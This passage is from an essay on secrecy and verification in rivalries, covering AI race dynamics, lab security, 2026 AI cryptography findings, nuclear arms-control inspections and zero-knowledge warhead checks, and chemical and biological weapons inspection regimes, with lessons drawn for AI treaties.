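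Keeping code and ideas private may help a small group to monopolise the benefits of AI. Bostrom favours partial openness, in which outsiders can contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals. A race makes even partial openness harder to maintain. The 2026 paper *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that racing is likely to promote secrecy, which would hinder public debate about the risks.

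Economists have reason to expect that countries won't keep their strength secret if they can prove it. The strongest country gains by proving its strength, so everyone will assume that a country that stays silent is weaker. The strongest of the silent countries then gains by speaking up, and this process, called unravelling, continues until silence reveals weakness. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) shows how unravelling can fail when the proof also reveals other information.

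In their example, two countries dispute some territory. The first doesn't know whether the second's army is weak or strong, or which of two places is its vulnerable spot. The first would gain by attacking the right place but lose even more by attacking the wrong one, so it won't attack with only an even chance of choosing correctly. Inspectors sent to assess the army would also find the vulnerable spot, another case of the transparency-security trade-off, so a strong country keeps them out. If the first country thinks its rival is probably weak, it offers too little to settle the dispute, and the two fight a war that proof of strength could have prevented.

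DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each side disclose its secrets only to a rival that has made a matching commitment about what it will disclose and how it will act afterwards. The second country would admit inspectors only if the first had bound itself to offer acceptable terms and not to attack the vulnerable spot. Simply swapping secrets wouldn't be enough, because the first country could learn the location and then attack. If the parties can make such commitments and can't fake what they disclose, they can reach any feasible outcome, including any peaceful settlement, that each prefers to being punished by the others.

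One version of the scheme uses computer programs whose decisions depend on each other's code. Governments can't bind themselves so completely, and DiGiovanni and Clifton present their result as an upper limit on what very transparent agents could achieve. But their example shows that reciprocal disclosure is of little use unless each side is also limited in what it can do with what it learns.

*The IAEA Solution* describes a simpler bargain, in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The leader keeps its most dangerous secrets, and under some conditions neither side gains by breaking the pact.

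### Locking down the laboratories

Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness argued for far more secrecy than AI companies practised in 2024. Aschenbrenner thought the leading American companies treated security as an afterthought and that China could easily steal their model weights and algorithmic secrets. The essay called for data centres to be cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, and for researchers to be strictly vetted and work in secure rooms. It said companies would need the government's help to do this.

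Part of the argument was that if China stole the key secrets, the American lead might shrink from years to months, and neither country would dare to slow down to solve a safety problem. The race model supports this reasoning. In the earlier example, a leader 1.1 ahead could take every precaution. If theft brought its rival within 0.3, the risk of disaster would rise from zero to 70%.

Aschenbrenner cites a precedent from 1940, when the physicist Leo Szilard pressed Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could work in a nuclear reactor. German physicists wrongly ruled out graphite and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. They never completed a working reactor, although they had other problems too. But Germany's secrecy helped drive the American project, because the Americans didn't know how little progress the Germans had made. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert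 Einstein, who later said he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known the Germans would fail.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang replied that no country should expect to win such a race in secret. Rivals would spy on the project and see its data centres by satellite. A state that feared permanent domination could secretly corrupt the training runs, attack the power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence.

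They also want strong protection for model weights, mainly to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors. It is harder to decide how well a project should protect itself from a rival government. If China expected to lose its ability to monitor an American project, it might attack while it still could, or speed up its own work, assuming the Americans were far ahead.

Security can still help cooperation. Suppose the United States and China agreed to lock away a model too dangerous to use. The agreement would do little good if a third government or a criminal gang could copy the weights and run the model without its safeguards. If the model later appeared elsewhere, neither side could easily tell whether its partner had broken the agreement or been robbed. A developer that trusts its security can also pause to fix a problem without fearing that a thief will use the delay to catch up.

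These benefits come from protecting the weights and the most sensitive methods. They don't require a government to hide that a project exists, how large it is or what safety rules it follows. Rivals would need to know these things to trust an agreement. Aschenbrenner's measures could make such facts harder to share, because vetted researchers in secure rooms can't easily discuss a safety problem with foreign colleagues or the public.

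### The cryptography findings of 2026

AI companies faced a similar choice in 2026, when their models began to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gave details of improved attacks on two algorithms. The attacks did not affect any system in use.

Later findings were more sensitive. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American code-breaking agency, about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies hadn't broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. According to VandeHei, the Trump administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them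 did. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the results. Barrett (2026) wrote in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA has disputed reports that it requested a pause.

On December 5 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted officials on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and exact timelines, and tightened security around their most capable models. They also urged everyone to speed up the switch to newer standards that rest on different mathematics, and planned to move their own systems by the first half of 2027.

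Two competitors and a government coordinated a public warning without publishing the dangerous details. Defenders learned what to do, but outsiders could not easily judge how urgent it was. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that on December 2 the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", while a joint statement from the NSA and two other federal bodies that same day found no immediate and widespread threat. The companies' statement didn't resolve the discrepancy, because it named no affected algorithm.

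The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) argues that people can trust a cryptographic system only after experts have tried hard to break it, and that a slowdown would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Goldwasser has a financial interest in this view, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products. But it has some support, because two laboratories found weaknesses separately, though they haven't disclosed whether these were the same.

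If others are likely to make the same discoveries, secrecy can only delay them. In cryptography that delay is valuable because defenders already have replacement standards and need time to install them. Nobody has a comparable fix for a superintelligence that escapes human control, so hiding a method for building superintelligence would help only if researchers used the delay to make progress on safety.

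A secret pause also does little to persuade a rival to pause. If the American companies did stop their cryptography research, China could not confirm it and so had no new reason to hold back. The public warning may even have encouraged foreign code-breakers by signaling that there was something to find.

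## How did nuclear rivals reach agreements without giving up their secrets?

The United States and the Soviet Union closely guarded their nuclear forces, but in 1972 they agreed to limit their nuclear missiles, and by the 1990s each was letting the other's officers count warheads inside its missile bases. Several earlier attempts at agreement had failed, only partly because of secrecy.

### Three early failures

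In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear bombs, proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mining onwards. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations. A country that broke the rules would face punishment that no great power could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and controls discussed later. It abstained when a UN commission voted on the plan that December, and the plan was never adopted.

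Soviet leaders regarded foreign inspectors as spies, and they were running a secret bomb project that led to a first test in 1949. But the Baruch Plan would have failed even if inspectors could have seen only bomb work, because the Soviet Union would still have had to open its mines and laboratories while the United States held the only bombs, and to give up its veto in an organisation where it was usually outvoted.

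Secrecy mattered more in 1955, when President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which the United States and the Soviet Union would exchange plans of their military installations and photograph each other's territory from the air. Khrushchev dismissed the idea as espionage. The exchange would have been lopsided, because much about American forces was already public, while photographs would have shown that the Soviet bomber force was weaker than Americans feared. The refusal protected that secret only briefly, because American spy planes began crossing the Soviet Union in 1956 and satellites took over in 1960.

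A ban on nuclear tests came closer to success. Other countries could detect tests in the atmosphere by sampling the fallout, but the instruments of the time could not always tell an underground test from a small earthquake. The United States therefore wanted the right to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. It first asked for about 20 visits a year and had come down to seven by early 1963. The Soviet Union offered two or three, then withdrew the offer. Khrushchev later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors travelling around the Soviet Union would have discovered how weak the country was.

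The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over whether to allow three or seven inspections, and they had not settled how large an area each team could search. In August 1963 they and Britain signed a partial test ban instead. It covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could detect from outside the others' territory. The superpowers went on testing underground for almost three decades. This outcome fits the weaker claim that secrecy rules out some agreements but leaves others open.

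### Limiting what satellites could count

By the end of the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both had reconnaissance satellites, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) relied on them to check compliance. An interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, meaning silos and submarine tubes. Satellites could count silos because they take many months to dig and don't move. They couldn't count missiles in storage or the warheads under a missile's nose cone, though these would have mattered more in a war.

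The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed on the same day, restricted defences against missiles and gave legal protection to a kind of spying. Each side would check the other's compliance from outside, using its own satellites, signals intelligence and other "national technical means". Each promised not to interfere with the other's means or deliberately conceal things from them. The physicists Garwin and Sagdeev credit the treaty with setting this precedent. Seventeen years earlier, Khrushchev had rejected aerial photography as espionage.

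The arrangement could catch a large breach. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty prohibited such a radar. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, but in 1989 it admitted the violation and later dismantled the radar.

The 1972 freeze also failed to limit warheads, and both countries began fitting several to a single missile. SALT II, signed in 1979, dealt with this through a counting rule. If either side had ever tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every launcher for that type counted as having a multiple-warhead missile. Satellites couldn't see how many warheads a missile carried, so the rule relied on flight tests, which each side's intelligence agencies could observe.

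The US Senate never ratified SALT II, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) reports that both countries nevertheless observed the treaty until 1986 without on-site inspections. Each side checked the other's compliance using satellites, intercepted signals and spies. Neither had to disclose its warhead designs, war plans or the positions of its submarines at sea.

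### Inspectors at the factory gate

Satellites were less useful for counting small missiles on trucks, which could be hidden in a forest or a shed. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 therefore banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Neither side had to keep count under a total ban, because finding a single missile after the deadline for destroying them would prove a breach.

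Inspectors watched the two countries destroy 2,692 missiles. Each side could also keep inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for 13 years, at Votkinsk in the Soviet Union and Magna in Utah. Votkinsk was hard to monitor because it still made a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, with a stage that looked like one from the banned SS-20. The American inspectors stayed outside the production halls. At the gate, they measured vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile and X-rayed part of a missile's canister to tell the two types apart. Each country could remove the warhead and guidance system before destroying a missile, so the inspectors never had to see either.

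The Soviet Union accepted all this after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and changed its attitude to inspection. The American government had also demanded the right to inspect suspicious sites almost anywhere, apparently expecting a refusal. When it seemed the Soviet side might agree, American intelligence agencies and defence companies objected to having Soviet inspectors in their own buildings, and the government dropped the demand.

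The INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States left the treaty in 2019. American intelligence had detected the suspected breach without inspectors, but detecting it didn't persuade Russia to stop.

### Counting warheads under a cover

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 went further. Its parties exchanged data on the numbers and locations of their long-range weapons. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* lists twelve kinds of inspection and exhibition that they used to check the data. The treaty counted each type of missile as carrying a fixed number of warheads, and inspectors could look at the front of a missile to confirm that it carried no more.

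The host could cover the reentry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere, because their shape and arrangement were secret. But a cover might also hide an extra warhead, so the two governments had to negotiate how inspectors could check it. According to U.S. Department of Defense documents, Russia agreed to extra measurements, visual examination and seals for the SS-25, to confirm that the cover sat exactly as it had in an earlier demonstration. For the American Trident II missile, the department's procedures gave Russian inspectors 15 minutes to view the cover. Two pairs of inspectors then watched as American staff took one measurement for each pair. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Annex 1 to the Inspection Protocol* applied size criteria to containers and vehicles, so inspectors had no reason to open any that were too small to hold a missile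 or another item they were counting.

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, it was the first treaty to check how many warheads missiles carried. It also required an identifying tag on every missile and bomber. When inspectors arrived at a missile base, the host told them how many reentry vehicles were on each missile. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted for themselves. Each side could make up to ten of these inspections a year, plus eight at places such as storage and repair sites. The official tally, *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*, recorded 14 American and 12 Russian inspections by October of that year.

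Such sampling can deter a large breach much better than a small one. Suppose one side secretly put extra warheads on 10% of its missiles, and inspectors chose ten missiles at random. They would find at least one overloaded missile with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If only 2% of the missiles were overloaded, the probability would fall to 18%. Sampling was still good enough for two countries with more than a thousand deployed warheads each, since a few more warheads would have changed little.

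The Heritage Foundation, which opposed New START, complained that it kept only two of the earlier START treaty's checks relatively intact. New START dropped the permanent monitors at missile plants. American officials worried less about hidden missiles than they had in the 1980s, when the Soviet Union built dozens a year. They also accepted that the treaty left out stored warheads and short-range nuclear weapons, which Russia has more of than the United States.

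By early 2023, the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections under New START. Each side learned how many warheads sat on particular missiles without revealing how its own warheads worked. This shows that secretive rivals can verify at least some agreements.

### How New START ended

The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. According to *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023), Russia refused an inspection that the United States had just announced in August 2022, less than six months after Russia invaded Ukraine. In November it cancelled a meeting on the dispute at the last minute, and in February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. Putin said the United States and NATO wanted Russia's strategic defeat and asked whether Russia was supposed to let them tour its nuclear facilities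 anyway (CNN, 2023).

Russia also complained that sanctions made it hard for its inspectors to travel, and that it couldn't confirm whether the United States had properly converted 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 bombers to non-nuclear use. It said that Ukraine, with American help, had tried to strike the bases the Americans wanted to inspect. The United States disputed all of this.

The complaint about the bases is an example of the transparency-security trade-off, because a visit is more dangerous when the visitor's government is helping the host's enemy. But the United States had watched those bases by satellite for decades, and Russia had accepted the same inspections for nine years. The analyst Andrey Baklitskiy, whom Bugos quotes, called the suspension "a political decision". The war had changed how Russia saw the inspectors, much as American attempts to overthrow Saddam Hussein shaped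 how Iraq saw the inspectors there.

The United States could still see a good deal without inspectors. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the U.S. State Department expressed high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits in 2024, though it thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that this suspicion came from national technical means. Inspections and data exchanges would have helped, but the State Department acknowledged that even they would not have removed all doubt. It did not conclude that Russia's violations threatened American national security.

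New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). It wanted a new treaty that would cover all Russian nuclear weapons and also deal with China's growing arsenal. China said the United States and Russia should make cuts first because their arsenals were larger.

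In November 2026, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They gave no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reported that their statement included no steps toward nuclear limits, although Xi left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before any talks.

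These governments disagree mostly about which weapons and countries a treaty should cover, and better ways of protecting secrets would not settle that. Secrecy would still affect the form of a new treaty, because Russia opposes intrusive inspections. Morić and Korda propose using satellites again, with more help from the country being observed. That country could open silo doors as a satellite passed, paint codes on mobile launchers, or briefly expose the reentry vehicles on a missile. Satellite images couldn't distinguish a real warhead from a decoy, but they could establish the maximum number of warheads.

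### Proving that a warhead is real

None of these treaties limited warheads in storage. A treaty that did would need a way to confirm that a container holds a genuine warhead, and the obvious measurements would reveal the design. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution in *Nature*, adapted from the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic procedure that convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their version is meant to show that two objects are the same.

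Inspectors begin with a warhead that they have good reason to think is real, perhaps because they picked it at random from a deployed missile. They compare other objects with this reference. A machine sends neutrons through an object into a grid of detectors behind it. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts would normally form a picture of the inside. To prevent this, the host secretly gives each detector a starting count, chosen so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same total. These invented numbers show how it works:

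| Detector | Starting count | Neutrons through a real warhead | Total | Neutrons through a fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,200 |
| B | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |
| C | 450 | 550 | 1,000 | 400 | 850 |

The inspectors see only the totals. A real warhead gives a total of about 1,000 at every detector, so they learn nothing about its shape or materials. *ZKPs* (2020), a survey of zero-knowledge methods, compares this to laying a photograph over its negative, which leaves a flat grey. Neutron counts vary randomly, and inspectors could learn something about the warhead from the size of that variation, so the host adds matching random variation to the starting counts.

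A dishonest host might choose starting counts that suit the fake. To guard against this, the host must prepare two supposedly identical sets of detectors, and the inspectors randomly choose which set goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the other object. If the host has adjusted one set to suit the fake, that set has an even chance of ending up behind the real warhead and giving the wrong totals. Over ten rounds with new detectors each time, the host has a 1 in 1,024 chance of never being caught. Adjusting both sets doesn't help, because the real warhead would then fail every time.

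Researchers at Princeton later built a working version, described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), that could detect whether two arrangements of metal cubes matched. The detectors had no electronics, so neither side had to worry that the other had hidden a program in them. Comparing live warheads in front of a rival's inspectors would be much harder than comparing cubes in a laboratory.

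No treaty uses the method, mainly because none has needed it. To use it, governments would also have to agree on a reference warhead and track each warhead after its test. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a software prototype for the tracking. Each side would give its rival coded records that the rival couldn't read and the owner couldn't secretly change later. It would then use zero-knowledge proofs to show that the records complied with the treaty. But neither the test nor the tracking can reveal a warhead that its owner never declared.

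### Do AI projects resemble missiles?

Like missile silos, the largest AI data centres take a long time to build and are visible from satellites. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, limits what the parties can count, as the SALT negotiators did. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would fit in a small room, hidden from satellites, so the draft also relies on supply-chain records, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

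A limit on computing power also weakens with time, because better algorithms let developers train a more capable model with the same number of operations. New START's cap of 1,550 warheads, by contrast, meant much the same in 2021 as in 2011, even though the treaty expressly let both sides modernise their weapons. To compensate for better algorithms, the draft AI treaty also restricts some research, which satellites cannot monitor.

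Software is also easy to copy. Inspectors can confirm that a missile is gone by watching it being cut up, but a government could delete a model's weights in front of them and keep another copy on a drive in a safe. A treaty that relied on counting models would therefore be close to worthless, but one that counted the chips needed to train or run them might be useful.

Undetected cheating could also matter more with superintelligence than with nuclear weapons. The United States could tolerate doubt about a few Russian warheads because they would not have changed the outcome of a war. If a single hidden project might produce a superintelligence, an 18% chance of catching it would be too low to reassure other countries.

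Zero-knowledge proofs may be easier to apply to AI than to warheads, because cryptographers invented them for computations and training a model is a computation. Physicists had to find a way to apply them to solid objects. But a proof about a declared training run doesn't rule out undeclared runs, just as a test of a declared warhead doesn't rule out undeclared warheads.

Missile bases also differ from data centres in who owns them. The bases belong to governments and are used only for missiles, so New START's inspectors could visit one without exposing anyone's commercial secrets. A data centre may belong to a company and run the work of thousands of customers who never agreed to an inspection. Governments have faced that problem more with chemicals, which private companies make in ordinary factories, than with missiles.

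## What happened when treaties reached into private companies' plants?

When governments tried to open privately owned chemical and drug plants to international weapons inspectors, companies objected that the inspectors would take trade secrets, as nuclear companies had before them. The Chemical Weapons Convention overcame the objection, and its inspectors have made about 5,000 visits to industrial sites since it took effect in 1997. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. Its members spent more than six years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001.

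### How the chemical industry came round

Many ingredients of nerve agents and mustard gas are also used in pesticides, flame retardants and inks, so inspectors who saw only military sites could have missed a weapons programme. *Freeing the World of Chemical Weapons* (2007) calls the Chemical Weapons Convention the first multilateral treaty to verifiably ban an entire category of unconventional weapons. Verifying the ban required access to ordinary factories. When negotiators in Geneva discussed such access in the 1980s, chemical companies feared that inspections would expose their recipes, production costs and customer lists.

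Iraq's use of poison gas in the 1980s helped persuade the chemical industry to support a ban, because some Western companies had sold Iraq ingredients and equipment for making it. The industry wanted to distance itself from those sales, and it expected tighter export controls anyway. The main American trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, decided to help write the rules. In 1989 industry representatives met governments in Canberra and backed a ban. The resulting treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, also restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that don't join. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, the association estimated that staying out could cost American companies up to $600 million a year in exports.

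Governments also tested inspections before they agreed on the treaty's text. American officials held a trial at a chemical plant in West Virginia in 1989, and other countries held trials at their own plants. Companies could find out which secrets an inspector was likely to see, and negotiators learned what the treaty had to protect. Britain ran practice inspections at some of its military sites and concluded that a well-prepared host could answer the inspectors' questions without revealing much else.

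In 1984 the United States proposed inspections at almost any site, at short notice and with no right of refusal. By 1991 it wanted more protection for its own secret facilities. The compromise was managed access, under which the host may cover sensitive items but must answer the inspectors' question another way. The treaty sets out managed access for inspections of suspected cheating. The Australian Government (1994) provided for it in the part of its law that covers both these inspections and ordinary compliance inspections.

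The *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* sets the rules on secrets for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which employs the inspectors. Inspectors may request only the information they need, and they may not record anything unrelated that they happen to see. Sensitive plans can stay locked up at the plant. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and in serious cases the head of the OPCW can waive a leaker's legal immunity. But the OPCW accepts no liability for leaks by its staff, so a company that lost a secret would have trouble getting compensation.

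Countries added their own protections. According to DESNZ, the British department that now administers the treaty, Britain consulted its chemical industry intensively before the treaty took effect. The American law of 1998 went further by letting the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbidding inspectors to take samples out of the country.

### One visit to an imagined plant

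Most plants open to inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention make none of the chemicals it lists as dangerous. The OPCW inspects them because their equipment is complex enough that their owners could convert it to weapons work. One such plant might make 1,050 tonnes a year of a flame retardant that isn't listed but contains phosphorus, as nerve agents do.

The host government gets 120 hours' notice and sends officials to escort the inspectors. India's national authority for the treaty, NACWC, makes protecting the plant's confidential information part of its escorts' job. Plant staff first brief the inspectors on what the site does. The visit might then go like this:

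| What the inspectors ask | What the host covers | What the host offers instead |
|---|---|---|
| Has this reactor made anything else? | Control-room screens showing temperatures and catalyst doses | Purchase, production and waste records, which the inspectors read on site |
| Could workers handle a nerve agent here? | The device that feeds in the catalyst | A walk around the reactor, its ventilation and its waste treatment |
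| Are there traces of a banned chemical? | The full composition of a sample | A test whose software reports only matches with listed chemicals |
| What is in the locked room? | A prototype of a new product | A short visit by one inspector |

The records allow a simple check. Suppose the factory bought 500 tonnes of phosphorus trichloride, which contains about 113 tonnes of phosphorus (22.5% by weight), and made 1,050 tonnes of flame retardant, which contains 105 tonnes (10%). If the waste records show the other 8 tonnes, the inspectors have accounted for all the phosphorus without learning anything about the temperatures or the catalyst.

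Inspectors can't rule out cheating from the books alone, because an error of 1% would amount to about a tonne of phosphorus, in principle enough for several tonnes of nerve agent. They also walk through the plant, where they would see the special containment and ventilation needed to make nerve agents without killing the workforce. Each piece of evidence is weak on its own, but a cheat would have to fake all of them consistently.

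### What inspectors have found, and what has leaked

The OPCW (2015) completed its 3,000th industry inspection in August 2015, and its annual totals since then bring the number to about 5,000 by March 2026. It plans 210 inspections this year, but its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) warns that travel costs, restrictions in several countries and poor security may make that impossible.

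These visits are less demanding than their number suggests. The American Chemical Society describes routine inspections as cooperative events that check what a country has declared. According to the OPCW (2025), 5,072 facilities were open to inspection at the end of 2024. That year, inspectors visited 137 of the 4,441 plants that make no listed chemicals, a rate of about one visit every 32 years for the average plant. They took samples in only six of the year's 200 industry inspections. They recorded no unresolved uncertainties about compliance, but after 108 visits they recommended that the country add information to its declarations. Exporting and importing countries also disagreed about 567 of the 807 large transfers of listed chemicals they declared for 2023.

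No inspector is publicly known to have passed a company's process to a competitor. The best-known breach involved the OPCW's inquiry into an alleged chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma. Outside investigators found that two former officials had disclosed highly protected information from the inquiry, according to Diplomat Magazine's *OPCW's Director-General Shares Report Findings with States Parties*. The OPCW also counted ten incidents in 2024 in which governments mishandled confidential information, down from 25 in 2023. Hackers regularly try to get into its systems.

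This is a good record, but it doesn't prove that inspections are harmless. A company might never learn that a competitor got its recipe from an inspector, and inspectors have little to steal on short visits that seldom involve samples. If AI inspections had to be more intrusive, confidential information would be at greater risk.

### The inspection that nobody has requested

Routine visits can't find a weapons plant that a country has never declared, so the treaty also lets any member demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member country. The inspected country can use managed access, but it can't refuse the inspection. Only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop it. No government has ever requested a challenge inspection.

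Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have had reason to suspect violations. Syria joined in 2013 and declared a weapons programme, but inspectors raised 26 issues about the accuracy of its declarations, and 19 remain open. The OPCW now thinks more than 100 locations may have been involved. Several governments have also accused Russia of keeping a secret chemical weapons programme.

Governments rarely explain why they haven't requested an inspection, but the incentives are fairly clear. The accuser has to give its reasons, which may expose a spy or an intercepted message. The accusation may also be wrong, or the inspectors may get in too late to find anything, since the host can take up to 108 hours after they reach the country to let them inside the site. A clean result would then help a cheat. The accused can retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser's laboratories. Governments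 also have gentler options, such as asking for an explanation or inviting OPCW experts to examine an attack on their own territory, as Britain did after the Salisbury poisoning of 2018. After almost three decades without a request, the first would look like a grave accusation even if its evidence were modest.

The threat may still deter some cheating, but the OPCW can't use the power unless a government requests it. The OPCW has received allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war, but its Director-General told the Council in March 2026 that the staff had no authority to act on their own initiative.

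### Can secrecy produce more disclosure?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, faced the problem of trade secrets earlier. In *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greco examined the IAEA's safeguards as a precedent for the chemical treaty. The agency's standard agreements require it to protect commercial and industrial secrets and to request only the information it needs. Countries can let inspectors study sensitive designs on their own premises instead of handing over copies. In 1997, the IAEA introduced an additional agreement that lets countries limit inspectors' access to protect commercial information ("managed access"), as long as inspectors can still reach a credible conclusion.

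Inspectors have been allowed even into uranium enrichment plants, whose centrifuges are valuable commercial technology and would also help a country build a bomb. In the early 1980s the IAEA and the countries that owned such plants agreed that inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls at about two hours' notice. Inspectors don't need to see inside a centrifuge, because they follow a set route and look for changes in the pipework that would suggest someone is making weapons-grade uranium.

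The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson built a general theory from such arrangements in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020). A government may know that another country is breaking a rule but keep quiet because speaking up would reveal how it found out. A company may be able to prove that a foreign subsidy harms it, but only with figures it wants to keep from competitors. Both should be more willing to share such information with an international body that can act on it and keep it secret. Carnegie and Carson therefore argue that secrecy within an institution can increase cooperation, contrary to the usual view that institutions work by making things public.

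Carnegie and Carson studied nuclear proliferation, trade disputes, war crimes and foreign investment, using statistics, interviews and archives. Their nuclear case was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which learned in 1991 that it had missed most of Iraq's weapons programme. The agency then became better at receiving and protecting intelligence from governments. Carnegie and Carson found that governments shared more intelligence with it after that, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

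The increase in sharing supports the theory more directly than the fall in suspected facilities, which could have had other causes. Iraq had frightened governments into taking proliferation more seriously, the Cold War had just ended, and the IAEA was gaining other new tools, such as tests for traces of uranium dust. Carnegie and Carson also acknowledge that governments with large intelligence services gain influence because they choose what to pass on, and that outsiders can't check the evidence behind the institution's decisions.

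Eight countries declared stocks of chemical weapons to the OPCW, and inspectors verified that all eight had destroyed them by July 2023. The OPCW still calls one of the eight "a State Party" because that country asked it to treat the name as highly protected information. The press has long identified it as South Korea. The government was willing to show inspectors weapons that it wanted to hide from the public.

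Confidentiality rules protect a host only if the inspectors obey them. Inspectors may also be working for a hostile government, as Iraq found in the 1990s. The theory also helps explain the lack of challenge inspections, because an accuser must share its suspicions with a council of 41 governments, some of them friendly to the accused.

### Why the biological treaty has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no system for checking compliance. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1995 the treaty's members began negotiating a protocol that would have required countries to declare their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and certain vaccine plants. Inspectors would have visited some declared sites at random and investigated suspected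 violations. The draft's confidentiality rules closely followed those of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

American drug companies opposed the random visits. A microbe that a company has spent years improving can be most of what a competitor needs, and an inspector could in theory carry it out on a swab and grow more. Chemical companies didn't have this worry because chemical samples don't reproduce. Drug companies also feared that an investigation could ruin a product's reputation even if it found nothing. Some had direct experience with foreign visits, including Pfizer, whose American plants Russian officials toured in 1994 under a separate arrangement between Russia, the United States and Britain. That arrangement soon broke down.

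The United States rejected the draft protocol on 25 July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would endanger national security and confidential business information, and would do little to catch or deter cheats. He said amendments could not fix it. That December the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate.

Trade secrets alone are a poor explanation for the American rejection of the protocol. Britain, Germany and Switzerland also have large drug industries, and their governments were willing to continue with it. British practice inspections at drug plants had suggested that managed access could protect commercial information. If trade secrets had been the main obstacle, the United States could have asked for tighter limits on visits. The draft already contained many concessions on access, some made at American request, and these made cheating harder to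 detect.

Military secrets better explain why the United States differed from its allies, since it had by far the largest biodefence programme. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed several secret projects within it. In one, a Pentagon agency had built a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment bought openly, to see whether terrorists could do the same. In another, the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. American officials said this work was defensive and therefore legal. But declaring it would have drawn attention to it, and other countries might have disagreed that it was legal.

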